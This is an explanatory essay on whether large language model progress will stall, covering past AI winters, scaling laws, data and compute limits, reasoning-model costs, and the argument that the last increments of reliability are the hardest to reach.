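# Will progress in large language models stall? AI winters, multiplying errors and the last 20% of usefulness

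## What an AI winter is, and what is in dispute

An AI winter is a long period in which funding for artificial intelligence falls sharply and interest declines too. By the usual count there have been two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993, and both followed years of large promises. Investors have since put large sums into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people expect a third winter because they think the models will stop improving, or will never become dependable enough to earn back what they cost. Others expect much more progress. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because people use "winter" for several different events, and partly because "the model can do it" may mean that the model succeeds every time or that it succeeded once.

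### How a language model works, and how an agent uses one

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, which start out random. Developers feed it passages from an enormous collection of text, compare its prediction for each next word with the word that actually follows, and adjust the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the function can reproduce grammar, many facts, and a good deal of programming and mathematics. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. When the model writes a reply, it picks one word at a time, usually with an element of chance, so it can answer the same question correctly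 on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

An agent is a model running in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor and a command line. The model writes a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and returns all of it to the model, which writes its next request. This continues until the model marks the job finished or the program reaches a limit on time or money. A long job can take hundreds of turns, and each builds on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

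### The two past winters

AI researchers made ambitious promises in the field's first decades. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that in much less than 25 years there would be the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes this prediction in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM.

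Machine translation was the first disappointment. The American government wanted Russian scientific papers in English, and in 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of chosen sentences cleanly. A government-appointed panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee or ALPAC (1966), later examined how well such systems translated ordinary scientific text. People who read raw machine output in physics were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When the Georgetown project had editors correct the output, the process took slightly longer and cost more than having a person translate from scratch. The committee called the early demonstrations "deceptively encouraging" and estimated that a decade of work had cost about $20 million.

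John Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the real figure nearer $12–13 million. He also complains, fairly, that the committee compared general systems working on unprepared text with a demonstration built for a restricted set of sentences. But he doesn't dispute that the translations were poor, and he says the committee's report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. After two months' work, he judged in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. He singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine facts grows far faster than the number of facts, so a method that handles a table-top of toy blocks can fail on anything larger. The report led British academics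 and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Haigh, however, writes that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

In the United States, AI's funding trouble had as much to do with the Vietnam War as with the field's results. In 1973 Congress, uneasy about military influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (from then on DARPA) from funding work without a direct military purpose. This hurt AI research because the field had depended largely on public money, as the National Research Council found in *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

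All this may not amount to a winter. Haigh found that the main professional society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. He argues that the famous laboratories lost funding while the field around them grew quickly. Membership measures interest, not funding, so his figures can't show that budgets held up. But if a winter requires both interest and funding to fall, the 1970s qualify in Britain and at a few elite American sites, and perhaps nowhere else.

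Few people dispute the later winter. The main AI product of the 1980s was the expert system, a program of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into working configurations. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also for Communications of the ACM. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in the technology, according to Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*. Governments added more out of fear of Japan, which had launched its own large computing programme.

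The phrase "AI winter" dates from the middle of this boom. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the Yale researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case: military self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", Japan gives up, every startup fails, big companies lose interest, and researchers rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He didn't think this very likely. His colleague Roger Schank was gloomier, because large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely worked in the field. He expected the groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected government funding to continue.

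Expert systems turned out to be brittle: their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules as the world changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything like that. The market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run the language of most AI research, also disappeared. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun had overtaken them and cost far less. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, and it later shifted its computing money towards numerical supercomputers. Haigh thinks the slump that followed lasted two decades, well past the usual end date of 1993.

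He also compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that now holds most corporate records. Both started at about the same time and in much the same way, with bold claims, impressive prototypes and startups close to universities. But relational databases thrived, and Oracle grew out of them. So how a boom begins tells you little about how it will end. The outcome depended on whether ordinary companies could use the technology and keep it running.

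### A plateau is not a winter

The history above doesn't distinguish between three events, any of which can happen without the others. The first is a plateau in capability, when systems stop gaining new abilities. The second is a plateau in usefulness, when people stop getting more value from the systems, whether or not the systems' abilities improve. The third is a fall in investment.

*The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Erich Grunewald, 2023) reports that corporate spending on AI fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015. The drop came three years after a breakthrough in computer vision revived neural networks, and two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI capabilities improved quickly throughout, and few people remember 2015 as an AI winter.

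Usefulness can stall while capability rises. Senator's example is medical diagnosis, where expert systems did some of their best-known work. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's day, so even a program that solved it would have saved the doctor little time. Usefulness can also grow after a technique stops advancing. Oracle and other database makers built rule-processing into their products after researchers had moved on from expert systems. Senator hopes for something similar now, an ending he calls "realism", in which a boom fades slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. He contrasts this with disillusionment, which brings a winter, and "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet eventually did.

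People sometimes use the term "AI winter" loosely. A speaker in *What happens if we have another AI winter* predicts "a bit of an AI winter" if AI has not transformed the economy by the end of the decade. The speaker means that progress will slow once companies can no longer afford ever-larger training runs. Spending would then stop growing, which is much less severe than a collapse.

Grunewald defined a winter more strictly, as a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI. He put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%, in reply to William Eden, who had forecast a winter largely because he thought AI systems were too unreliable for the most valuable work. Grunewald thought the earlier winters had less to do with recessions and hostile reports than with the failure to produce good results, and that good results would have attracted funding anyway.

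Readers of *The Prospect of an AI Winter* objected more to its test for a winter than to its optimism. One pointed out that the dot-com crash would probably have met the test, even though internet use kept growing. That reader put the chance of a 50% fall in AI investment above 30%, but thought an "AI autumn" more likely than a winter, with steady funding, wide use and fewer advances. Grunewald conceded that investment could halve without "a real winter worthy of the name". He replied that he had deliberately made the test easy to meet, to be charitable to Eden.

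The test also measures the fall from whatever level spending has reached, which matters more the longer a boom goes on. If investment grows eightfold and then halves, the drop meets the test for a winter, even though the field still has four times the money it began with. The test therefore works best as a necessary condition. A real winter would also have to last and involve a loss of interest.

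### Capability, reliability and nines

Here, capability means what a model can do at least some of the time, and reliability means how consistently it does it across repeated tries and small changes in the task. Grunewald gives the example of an experimenter, writing as janus, who asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to sort short lists of single-digit numbers. With one style of prompt, it sorted lists of five correctly 10 times out of 50. With another, it succeeded 38 times out of 50. On lists of ten, the better prompt worked only twice in 50 tries, which shows some capability but almost no reliability.

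When Grunewald gave ChatGPT lists of ten in 2023, it got five out of five right. He took this as typical, arguing that people focus on the newest things a model can do, which it does least reliably, and stop noticing older tasks once the model can do them reliably. This seems correct about where attention goes, but five tries are weak evidence of reliability. A model that is right only four times in five will still get five in a row about a third of the time.

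Engineers count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices. At one nine it gets 100 wrong, and someone has to check them all. At two nines it gets 10 wrong, and at three nines it gets one wrong. The step from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a chart of success rates, but it may determine whether the accounts department still has to check the invoices.

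How many nines a job needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. Lighthill made this point half a century ago when he compared AI with conventional engineering. His example was an automatic landing system for large aircraft, which used classical control technology and no AI. British regulators had certified it only after its makers convinced them that it would fail less than once in ten million times, which is seven nines. Someone who wants ten ideas for a birthday party can accept less than one nine.

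### Where the positions part

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Working as agents, alone or in large teams, such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and more than a billion people use it. Its usefulness is now hard to deny, so the dispute has moved to how dependable the models are and whether they will keep improving.

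Four questions divide the people who expect a stall from those who don't. The first is how errors accumulate. If every step of a long job carries the same small risk of an unrecoverable mistake, long jobs will almost always fail, but if agents notice and repair their mistakes, the chance of success is much higher. The second is whether a model that reached 90% reliability cheaply can reach 99.9% at a cost anyone will pay. The third is whether capability is still rising or the methods behind recent gains are close to used up. The fourth is whether investors who have been led to expect more would wait if the models fell short, or leave as they did in the late 1980s.

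## The case that improvement is running out

The research that convinced companies to build ever larger language models also gives the best reason to expect a plateau. It showed that models improve in a regular way as training runs grow, but it also implied that each improvement would cost several times as much as the one before.

### How a scaling law works

In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. Developers measure how well it does this by its loss. The loss on each word of a test passage is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3, and one in five gives 1.6. The model's loss is the average over the whole passage, and lower is better.

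Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as a power of three quantities: the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), the amount of training text, and compute, meaning the number of calculations in the training run. Each relation holds as long as the other two quantities aren't in short supply. For compute, the usual form is

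L = E + k × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict every next word.

Suppose that a is 0.05, E is small enough to ignore, and a company's last training run cost $100 million. To cut the loss by 10%, the company must multiply its compute by (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2. At constant prices, the next run would cost $820 million. A second 10% cut would cost $6.8 billion, and a third $56 billion. Halving the original loss would take about a million times the original compute. A larger exponent makes the increase smaller (at 0.1, each 10% cut takes 2.9 times the compute), but under any power law, each equal percentage cut multiplies the required compute by the same factor.

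Under that formula, the loss keeps falling as long as companies keep multiplying the compute, which they have done so far. Steep growth in compute can make diminishing returns look like steady progress. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest training runs grew at the same pace, the 8.2-fold step in the example would take about 21 months.

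So a lot depends on whether that growth can last. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) traces much of it to resources that already existed when ChatGPT appeared. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips quickly. Vast amounts of text were already in digital form. An industry can use up such resources much faster than it can replace them.

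The scaling law also predicts a model's loss, whereas customers pay for what the model can do. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that error falls as a power of compute, which experiments can test, from the claim that new abilities appear as error falls. They think experiments can't refute the second claim because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Even the predictions about loss are less reliable than the word "law" suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found the estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers had built them from small models. Companies therefore can't be sure that a tenfold larger training run will bring a useful new ability, and sceptics can't infer from a small drop in loss that it won't.

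### The supply of text

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training text, so a company with more compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 times the compute should put most of the increase into a larger model and use only about 3.5 times as much text. If parameters and text contribute equally to lowering the loss, the company should increase both by the same factor, which means 10 times the parameters and 10 times the text. Leading models already train on tens of trillions of words and word-pieces, and it isn't obvious where ten times as much good writing would come from.

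Some leading researchers think the supply of high-quality human text has already run out, a state they call "peak data". In one set of projections, cited by Stanford HAI, the research group Epoch AI estimates that it will run out between 2026 and 2032, under certain assumptions. The web is also filling up with machine-written text, which by one estimate has made up more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

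Models can write their own training text, but this has helped pretraining less than one might hope. Performance could collapse when researchers replaced real text with synthetic text, though keeping some real text prevented this. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of human text in large general models.

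Synthetic data does help in the later phases of training, and so does choosing text more carefully. The makers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, removed duplicates and selected for quality. One member of the family has about 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth of the figure Stanford HAI gives for xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several tests. That description is generous, because on one of those tests, the American high-school competition AIME, its chart shows an Olmo 3 model at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%. The smaller model failed three times as often, though it still came surprisingly close for its size.

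### The price of longer reasoning

In late 2024, reports spread that AI laboratories were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from their largest pretraining runs. By then OpenAI had introduced o1, a model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Developers train such reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Companies could now also scale the compute for this extra training and the compute a model uses on each question.

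In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, used OpenAI's own charts to estimate how much both were improving scores. On AIME, o1 went from roughly 20% correct to roughly 80% when it did about 100 times as much reasoning. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 percentage points. If an answer costs one cent when the model is right 20% of the time, it costs ten cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. Ord found much the same rate of improvement for Anthropic's first reasoning model, and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI.

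A company pays for a training run once and can spread the expense over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

Reinforcement learning did worse by Ord's estimate. A hundredfold increase in its compute took o1 only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Companies could afford such increases because they had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, it at first adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, and ten times as much still adds only 10%. But once the two phases cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought there might be room for one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and that cheap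 gains from reinforcement learning would then end.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it rests on a handful of charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the most important one. The slope also describes only what happens when one model gets a larger compute budget, and a better-trained successor can start from a higher score on the same budget. Ord's figures therefore make a good case that improving models by adding compute alone will become very expensive, but they don't show how quickly researchers will find better methods.

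### What the models may be missing

Other sceptics think the recipe itself is flawed. The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026) names Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as leaders of a growing group who consider the scaling laws broken. LeCun's complaint concerns what language models learn from. Text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, because writers take it for granted. A toddler knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, and learned it by pushing cups. LeCun thinks a system that can plan needs an internal model of the world, built from video and other sensory data, with which it can predict the results of its actions. (He also argues that errors multiply as a model writes, which is a separate matter and comes later.)

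LeCun's argument is a better reason to expect slow progress in robotics than to expect a general plateau. Mathematics and programming, where models have advanced most, require little knowledge of how physical objects behave. Some results do fit his view, such as a leading model reading analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time when models now beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). But leading models now train on images as well as text, so this failure can't be blamed on training with text alone.

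Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was among the most prominent champions of scaling, makes a broader argument. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he divides the field's recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says pretraining data is "very clearly finite" and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

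Sutskever is most bothered that models generalise much worse than people do. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. It apologises and introduces a second bug. Told about that one, it apologises again and brings back the first. Yet such models also excel on hard tests. Sutskever suspects this is because companies, wanting good scores at launch, design their reinforcement learning around tasks that resemble the tests. He describes one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first.

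Sutskever also points to waste in the training method. In the method's simple form, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. A value function would give the model a similar early signal by estimating how well it is doing partway through a task. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he doesn't think it would cure the poor generalisation, because a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

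He is still not a pessimist about AI. He runs a company trying to build superintelligence and expects AI to have a strong effect on the economy.

### Smaller models and the AI100 study

Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, disputes the belief that size is what makes a model better. Her essay *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach (2026) summarises in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, offers as evidence recent small models that beat older, much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats BLOOM with 176 billion.

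Hooker told The Indian Express that "just making the model bigger is done", because transformers no longer improve enough with size to justify it. She disagrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that pretraining was still bringing gains. Her objection is partly financial. Whatever gains remain, she doesn't think anyone will quadruple the size of their model in the next year, as companies used to. But she is optimistic about reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which she thinks deliver far more improvement for the money than pretraining. Hooker has a commercial interest here, since her new company, Adaption Labs, builds models that adapt as people use them.

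She and Ord can both be right about reinforcement learning, though their claims seem to conflict. Returns per dollar are high while spending is low, but Ord argues that spending won't stay low. Her comparisons are also evidence against a general plateau. A model with 8 billion parameters could outperform one with 180 billion only because developers had found better ways to train it, and they can use those methods on large models too.

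Every five years, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the twelve main conclusions of the November 2026 edition. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that it is "running into data and compute constraints", which are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and the compute a model uses while answering.

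Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel considers compute for the leading models too expensive and expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This closely resembles the view of Hooker, who was one of the panel's twelve members, so the study isn't independent support for her.

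The headline about running out of road can also mislead, because the panel describes a change of method and ends by concluding that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice for a talk on the study by its chair, Michael Wooldridge, lists as one topic why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

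### Earlier announcements of a wall

Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, the consensus was that the model was disappointing. Its test scores were only moderately higher than GPT-2's, even though it was more than 100 times larger, but two years later it looked like the start of an era.

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, gave several reasons to expect trouble with scaling. Data might run short. Some abilities, such as understanding what a speaker implies without stating it, might not improve with scale at all. The world might also not have enough compute. A manuscript he was contributing to estimated that mastering BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, by scaling would take just over a quarter of America's yearly electricity consumption.

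ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Chatbots now routinely understand that "I have an exam tomorrow" means no to a party invitation, and by the end of 2025 researchers had already replaced BIG-bench's tasks with harder ones. A quarter of American electricity consumption is roughly 115 gigawatts running all year, whereas Stanford HAI estimates that all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Marcus was right to worry about data, though, and continued improvement doesn't refute his main claim, that scaling alone would never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

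The next announcement came from inside the industry in late 2024, when Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery". (A year later, in Patel's interview, he moved the age of scaling to 2020–2025, so these dates are better treated as rough impressions.) *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from the same months, called it premature to declare the scaling of models dead. The following year was one of the fastest on record. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year. Stanford HAI also reports gains in language, reasoning and mathematics, but warns that the tests are becoming less reliable. This fits Sutskever's suspicion about training aimed at tests, though better test-taking can't explain all the progress that followed.

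The third round began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people thought the advance was too small to justify the new number. Ord's calculations and Sutskever's interview followed that autumn, though Sutskever also mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the AI100 panel now lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, because the leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or training sets.

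Marcus still thinks the sceptics are winning the argument. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he cites a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that there is probably another design to find, as large an advance as the transformer was over its predecessor. Fourteen months earlier Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. His remark is a real retreat from the idea that scale is enough. But he was advising people to look for the new design with AI's help, which suggests that he expects progress to continue.

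### Which limits remain

Several of these limits were real, and developers found ways around them. When larger models were no longer worth their cost, companies trained smaller ones better. When gains from pretraining slowed, improvement came instead from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The shortage of text matters less than it did, because a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, without anyone writing the answers first.

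That last solution works only where results are easy to check. A proof checker can verify a proof, and a test suite can catch many faults in a program, but no program can grade a business strategy or a letter to a grieving client as reliably. If Sutskever is right about generalisation, skills learned on checkable work will transfer poorly to other work, and companies will have to build training tasks for one occupation after another.

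Further gains also still require increasing resources. Each new method has brought easy gains at first, but a company can make those gains only once. Developers have so far found a new method each time the easy gains ran out, which is encouraging, but that record covers only a few years.

The claim that this way of improving is exhausted is therefore much better supported than the claim that improvement itself is exhausted. Sutskever and Hooker are each working on a replacement for the methods they criticise, and LeCun has proposed one. To establish the broader claim, someone would have to show that the replacements will fail too, and nobody has. The sceptics can fairly say that timing has become less predictable. Sutskever remarks that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment that they know will give them something for their money. A new idea, by contrast, might arrive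 next month or in ten years, and progress could plateau until it does.

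## The case that the last 20% of usefulness is the hardest part

Models could keep improving for years and still disappoint the people who paid for them. A system that does most of a job well may still be far from doing it alone, because the part it can't yet do is often the hardest. Sceptics about language models rely heavily on this argument, which is slightly older than the phrase "artificial intelligence".

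### From a 1952 conference to chatbots

At the first conference on machine translation, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 1952, the linguist William Bull attacked what he called "the 80 per cent fallacy" in *Problems of Vocabulary Frequency and Distribution* (1952). Word counts had shown that a few hundred words make up about 80% of ordinary text, and some people concluded that a very small vocabulary could express almost anything. Bull compared the word counters to someone who buys the nails for a house and thinks he practically owns it, because a house contains more nails than anything else. His counterexample was James Joyce's *Ulysses*, where about 1,000 words account for 80% of the novel's length but only 3.3% of the 29,899 different words Joyce used. The rare words also carry most of the message. Articles on brain surgery, for example, share their common terms,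 so the rare words distinguish one article from another.

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem argued that machine translation researchers had solved many problems quickly, but that these were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed". He thought that in 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world spending most of his working time on the subject. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. He had just visited most of the major American groups, and he called it an illusion that a working system was close, as many of them believed.

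Bar-Hillel gave a numerical example in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. If many of the words in a twenty-word Russian sentence have several possible English meanings, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts the number to about eighty. It has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but the four remaining words are the hard ones, and a wrong choice on any of them can ruin the sentence. He thought the last 20% would take "many, many times" the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would remain out of reach whatever anyone did.

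Programmers noticed something similar in their own work. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs joked that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Jon Bentley popularized this "ninety-ninety rule" in a 1985 magazine column. The percentages add up to 180 as a reference to how often software projects run late.

Several people have since applied the argument to modern AI. William Eden, whose forecast of a winter Grunewald disputed, wrote in 2023 that three or four nines of reliability are far harder to reach than one or two, and that systems with few nines can't do the most valuable work. In May 2024 Gary Marcus told The Verge that getting AI to be 80% correct is easy and that the final 20% may be the hardest part. That December Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor described a "capability-reliability gap", in which a model may be able to do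 a task but not consistently enough for a company to let it work unsupervised. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, spoke of a "march of nines".

These people make at least three different claims that sound alike. Bull and Bar-Hillel were mostly concerned with rare cases. Karpathy was describing how much work each improvement takes. Eden's main point was that a system which is right 80% of the time has much less than 80% of the value of one that is always right. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and none of them implies an AI winter without further assumptions.

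### Rare cases

Imagine a job that contains a million kinds of situation. The second most common kind turns up half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on down the list. (Word frequencies follow roughly this pattern.) The share of all occurrences that belongs to the k commonest kinds is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The sum on the right is about 14.4, which gives these results:

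| Share of occurrences covered | Kinds of situation needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 750 |
| 80% | about 56,000 |
| 90% | about 237,000 |
| 99% | about 866,000 |

A developer who teaches a system one kind at a time reaches 80% after fewer than 6% of the kinds. The last 20% takes the other 944,000, or about 17 times as many. Examples also become harder to find, since the rarest kind turns up once in about 14 million occurrences. A demonstration will probably go well because it will mostly involve common kinds.

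The example is artificial in that its list stops at a million kinds of situation, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes only about 120,000 more. In real jobs, new kinds of situation keep appearing, so the list is never complete.

The more important assumption is that the system learns each kind separately. Suppose the job is driving, and the million kinds are combinations of 100 types of road, 100 types of obstacle, and 100 conditions of weather and light. A system that learns each of these features, and how they usually combine, has about 300 things to learn instead of a million. It can cope with a fallen ladder on a wet roundabout at dusk even if it has never seen that combination.

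Some combinations behave unexpectedly. If one in a hundred needs special treatment, and these exceptions are as common among frequent situations as among rare ones, a system that generalises but hasn't learned the exceptions will still fail about 1% of the time. Generalisation then gets the system to 99% reliability easily, but reaching 99.9% requires learning thousands of exceptions. So the argument from rare cases depends on how well models generalise and how many exceptions remain.

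Bar-Hillel's best example shows how much generalisation can achieve. It is the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy called John who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. English speakers understand at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He added that even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, because people constantly infer new facts. For example, anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five.

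Today's language models have no trouble with the sentence. They picked up facts such as the sizes of pens, and much of the ability to draw inferences from them, by learning to predict text, so nobody had to write those facts in by hand. A single general method solved a whole class of difficult cases that Bar-Hillel expected to last forever.

Dwarkesh Patel made a similar objection when he interviewed Karpathy. He suggested that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from scratch, whereas language models now provide much of that already. If so, moving a model into a new occupation might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy agrees that the newer models are more general, but he doubts that they offer "magical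 generalization completely out of the box" and says they still have many gaps. This is close to Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people. Neither of them quantifies the gaps, although their size is what matters here.

Even many unsolved cases needn't do much commercial harm if the system can detect them. A translation program that handled 80% of sentences perfectly and marked the rest for a human translator would save most of the translator's time. Errors in the difficult sentences become a problem when the program doesn't mark them. In 1960 some researchers proposed accepting output that was smooth, complete and "95%" correct. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because readers would have few clues about which sentences were wrong. He preferred a program that printed several possible meanings, or left a passage ungrammatical, so that an editor would know where to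 look.

That warning applies to language models, whose wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones. Rare cases can cause an AI winter only if they matter to customers, generalisation leaves many of them unsolved, the models are bad at identifying the ones they can't handle, and investors lose patience before any of this changes.

### What another nine costs

A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine of reliability, and a product may need four more. Karpathy told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work", although he is often taken to mean that each nine is harder than the one before. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

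In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the writer Kevin Kelly describes this as workplace folklore and adds a harsher version in which each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the last. If the first nine costs $10 million, four nines cost $40 million in Karpathy's version and $11.1 billion in the harsher one. Bar-Hillel's view was closer to the harsher version, and he also thought some of the remainder was unachievable at any price. The ninety-ninety rule is about how much of the code is finished rather than failure rates, so it doesn't clearly support either version.

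Kelly argues that the next nine is expensive because doing more of the same rarely produces it. A website that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. To reach 99.99%, the company running it may need duplicate equipment, closer monitoring, and a different way of organising its staff. Managers can easily resist such changes because the existing arrangement already works well. Kelly's explanation is plausible, but it draws on experience with websites and silicon wafers and doesn't establish a law about language models.

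Assuming that each nine of reliability costs the same is not pessimistic by itself, because a team working at a steady rate would then cut failures tenfold at equal intervals. But each nine prevents only a tenth as many failures as the last. Among a million tasks, the first nine prevents 900,000 failures, the second 90,000, the third 9,000 and the fourth 900. If each nine costs $10 million, the cost of preventing one failure rises from about $11 for the first nine to about $11,000 for the fourth.

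Whether that is worth paying depends partly on how many tasks share the expense. $10 million is $10 per task over a million tasks, but one cent per task over a billion. This favours the makers of general models, provided that an improvement for one customer also helps the others. But Narayanan and colleagues say that the methods that make a system more reliable often depend on the application and differ from those that give it new abilities, so a bank and a hospital might each have to pay for their own third nine. However, they also observe that reasoning models seem to be more reliable as well as more capable, which is an improvement every customer can share.

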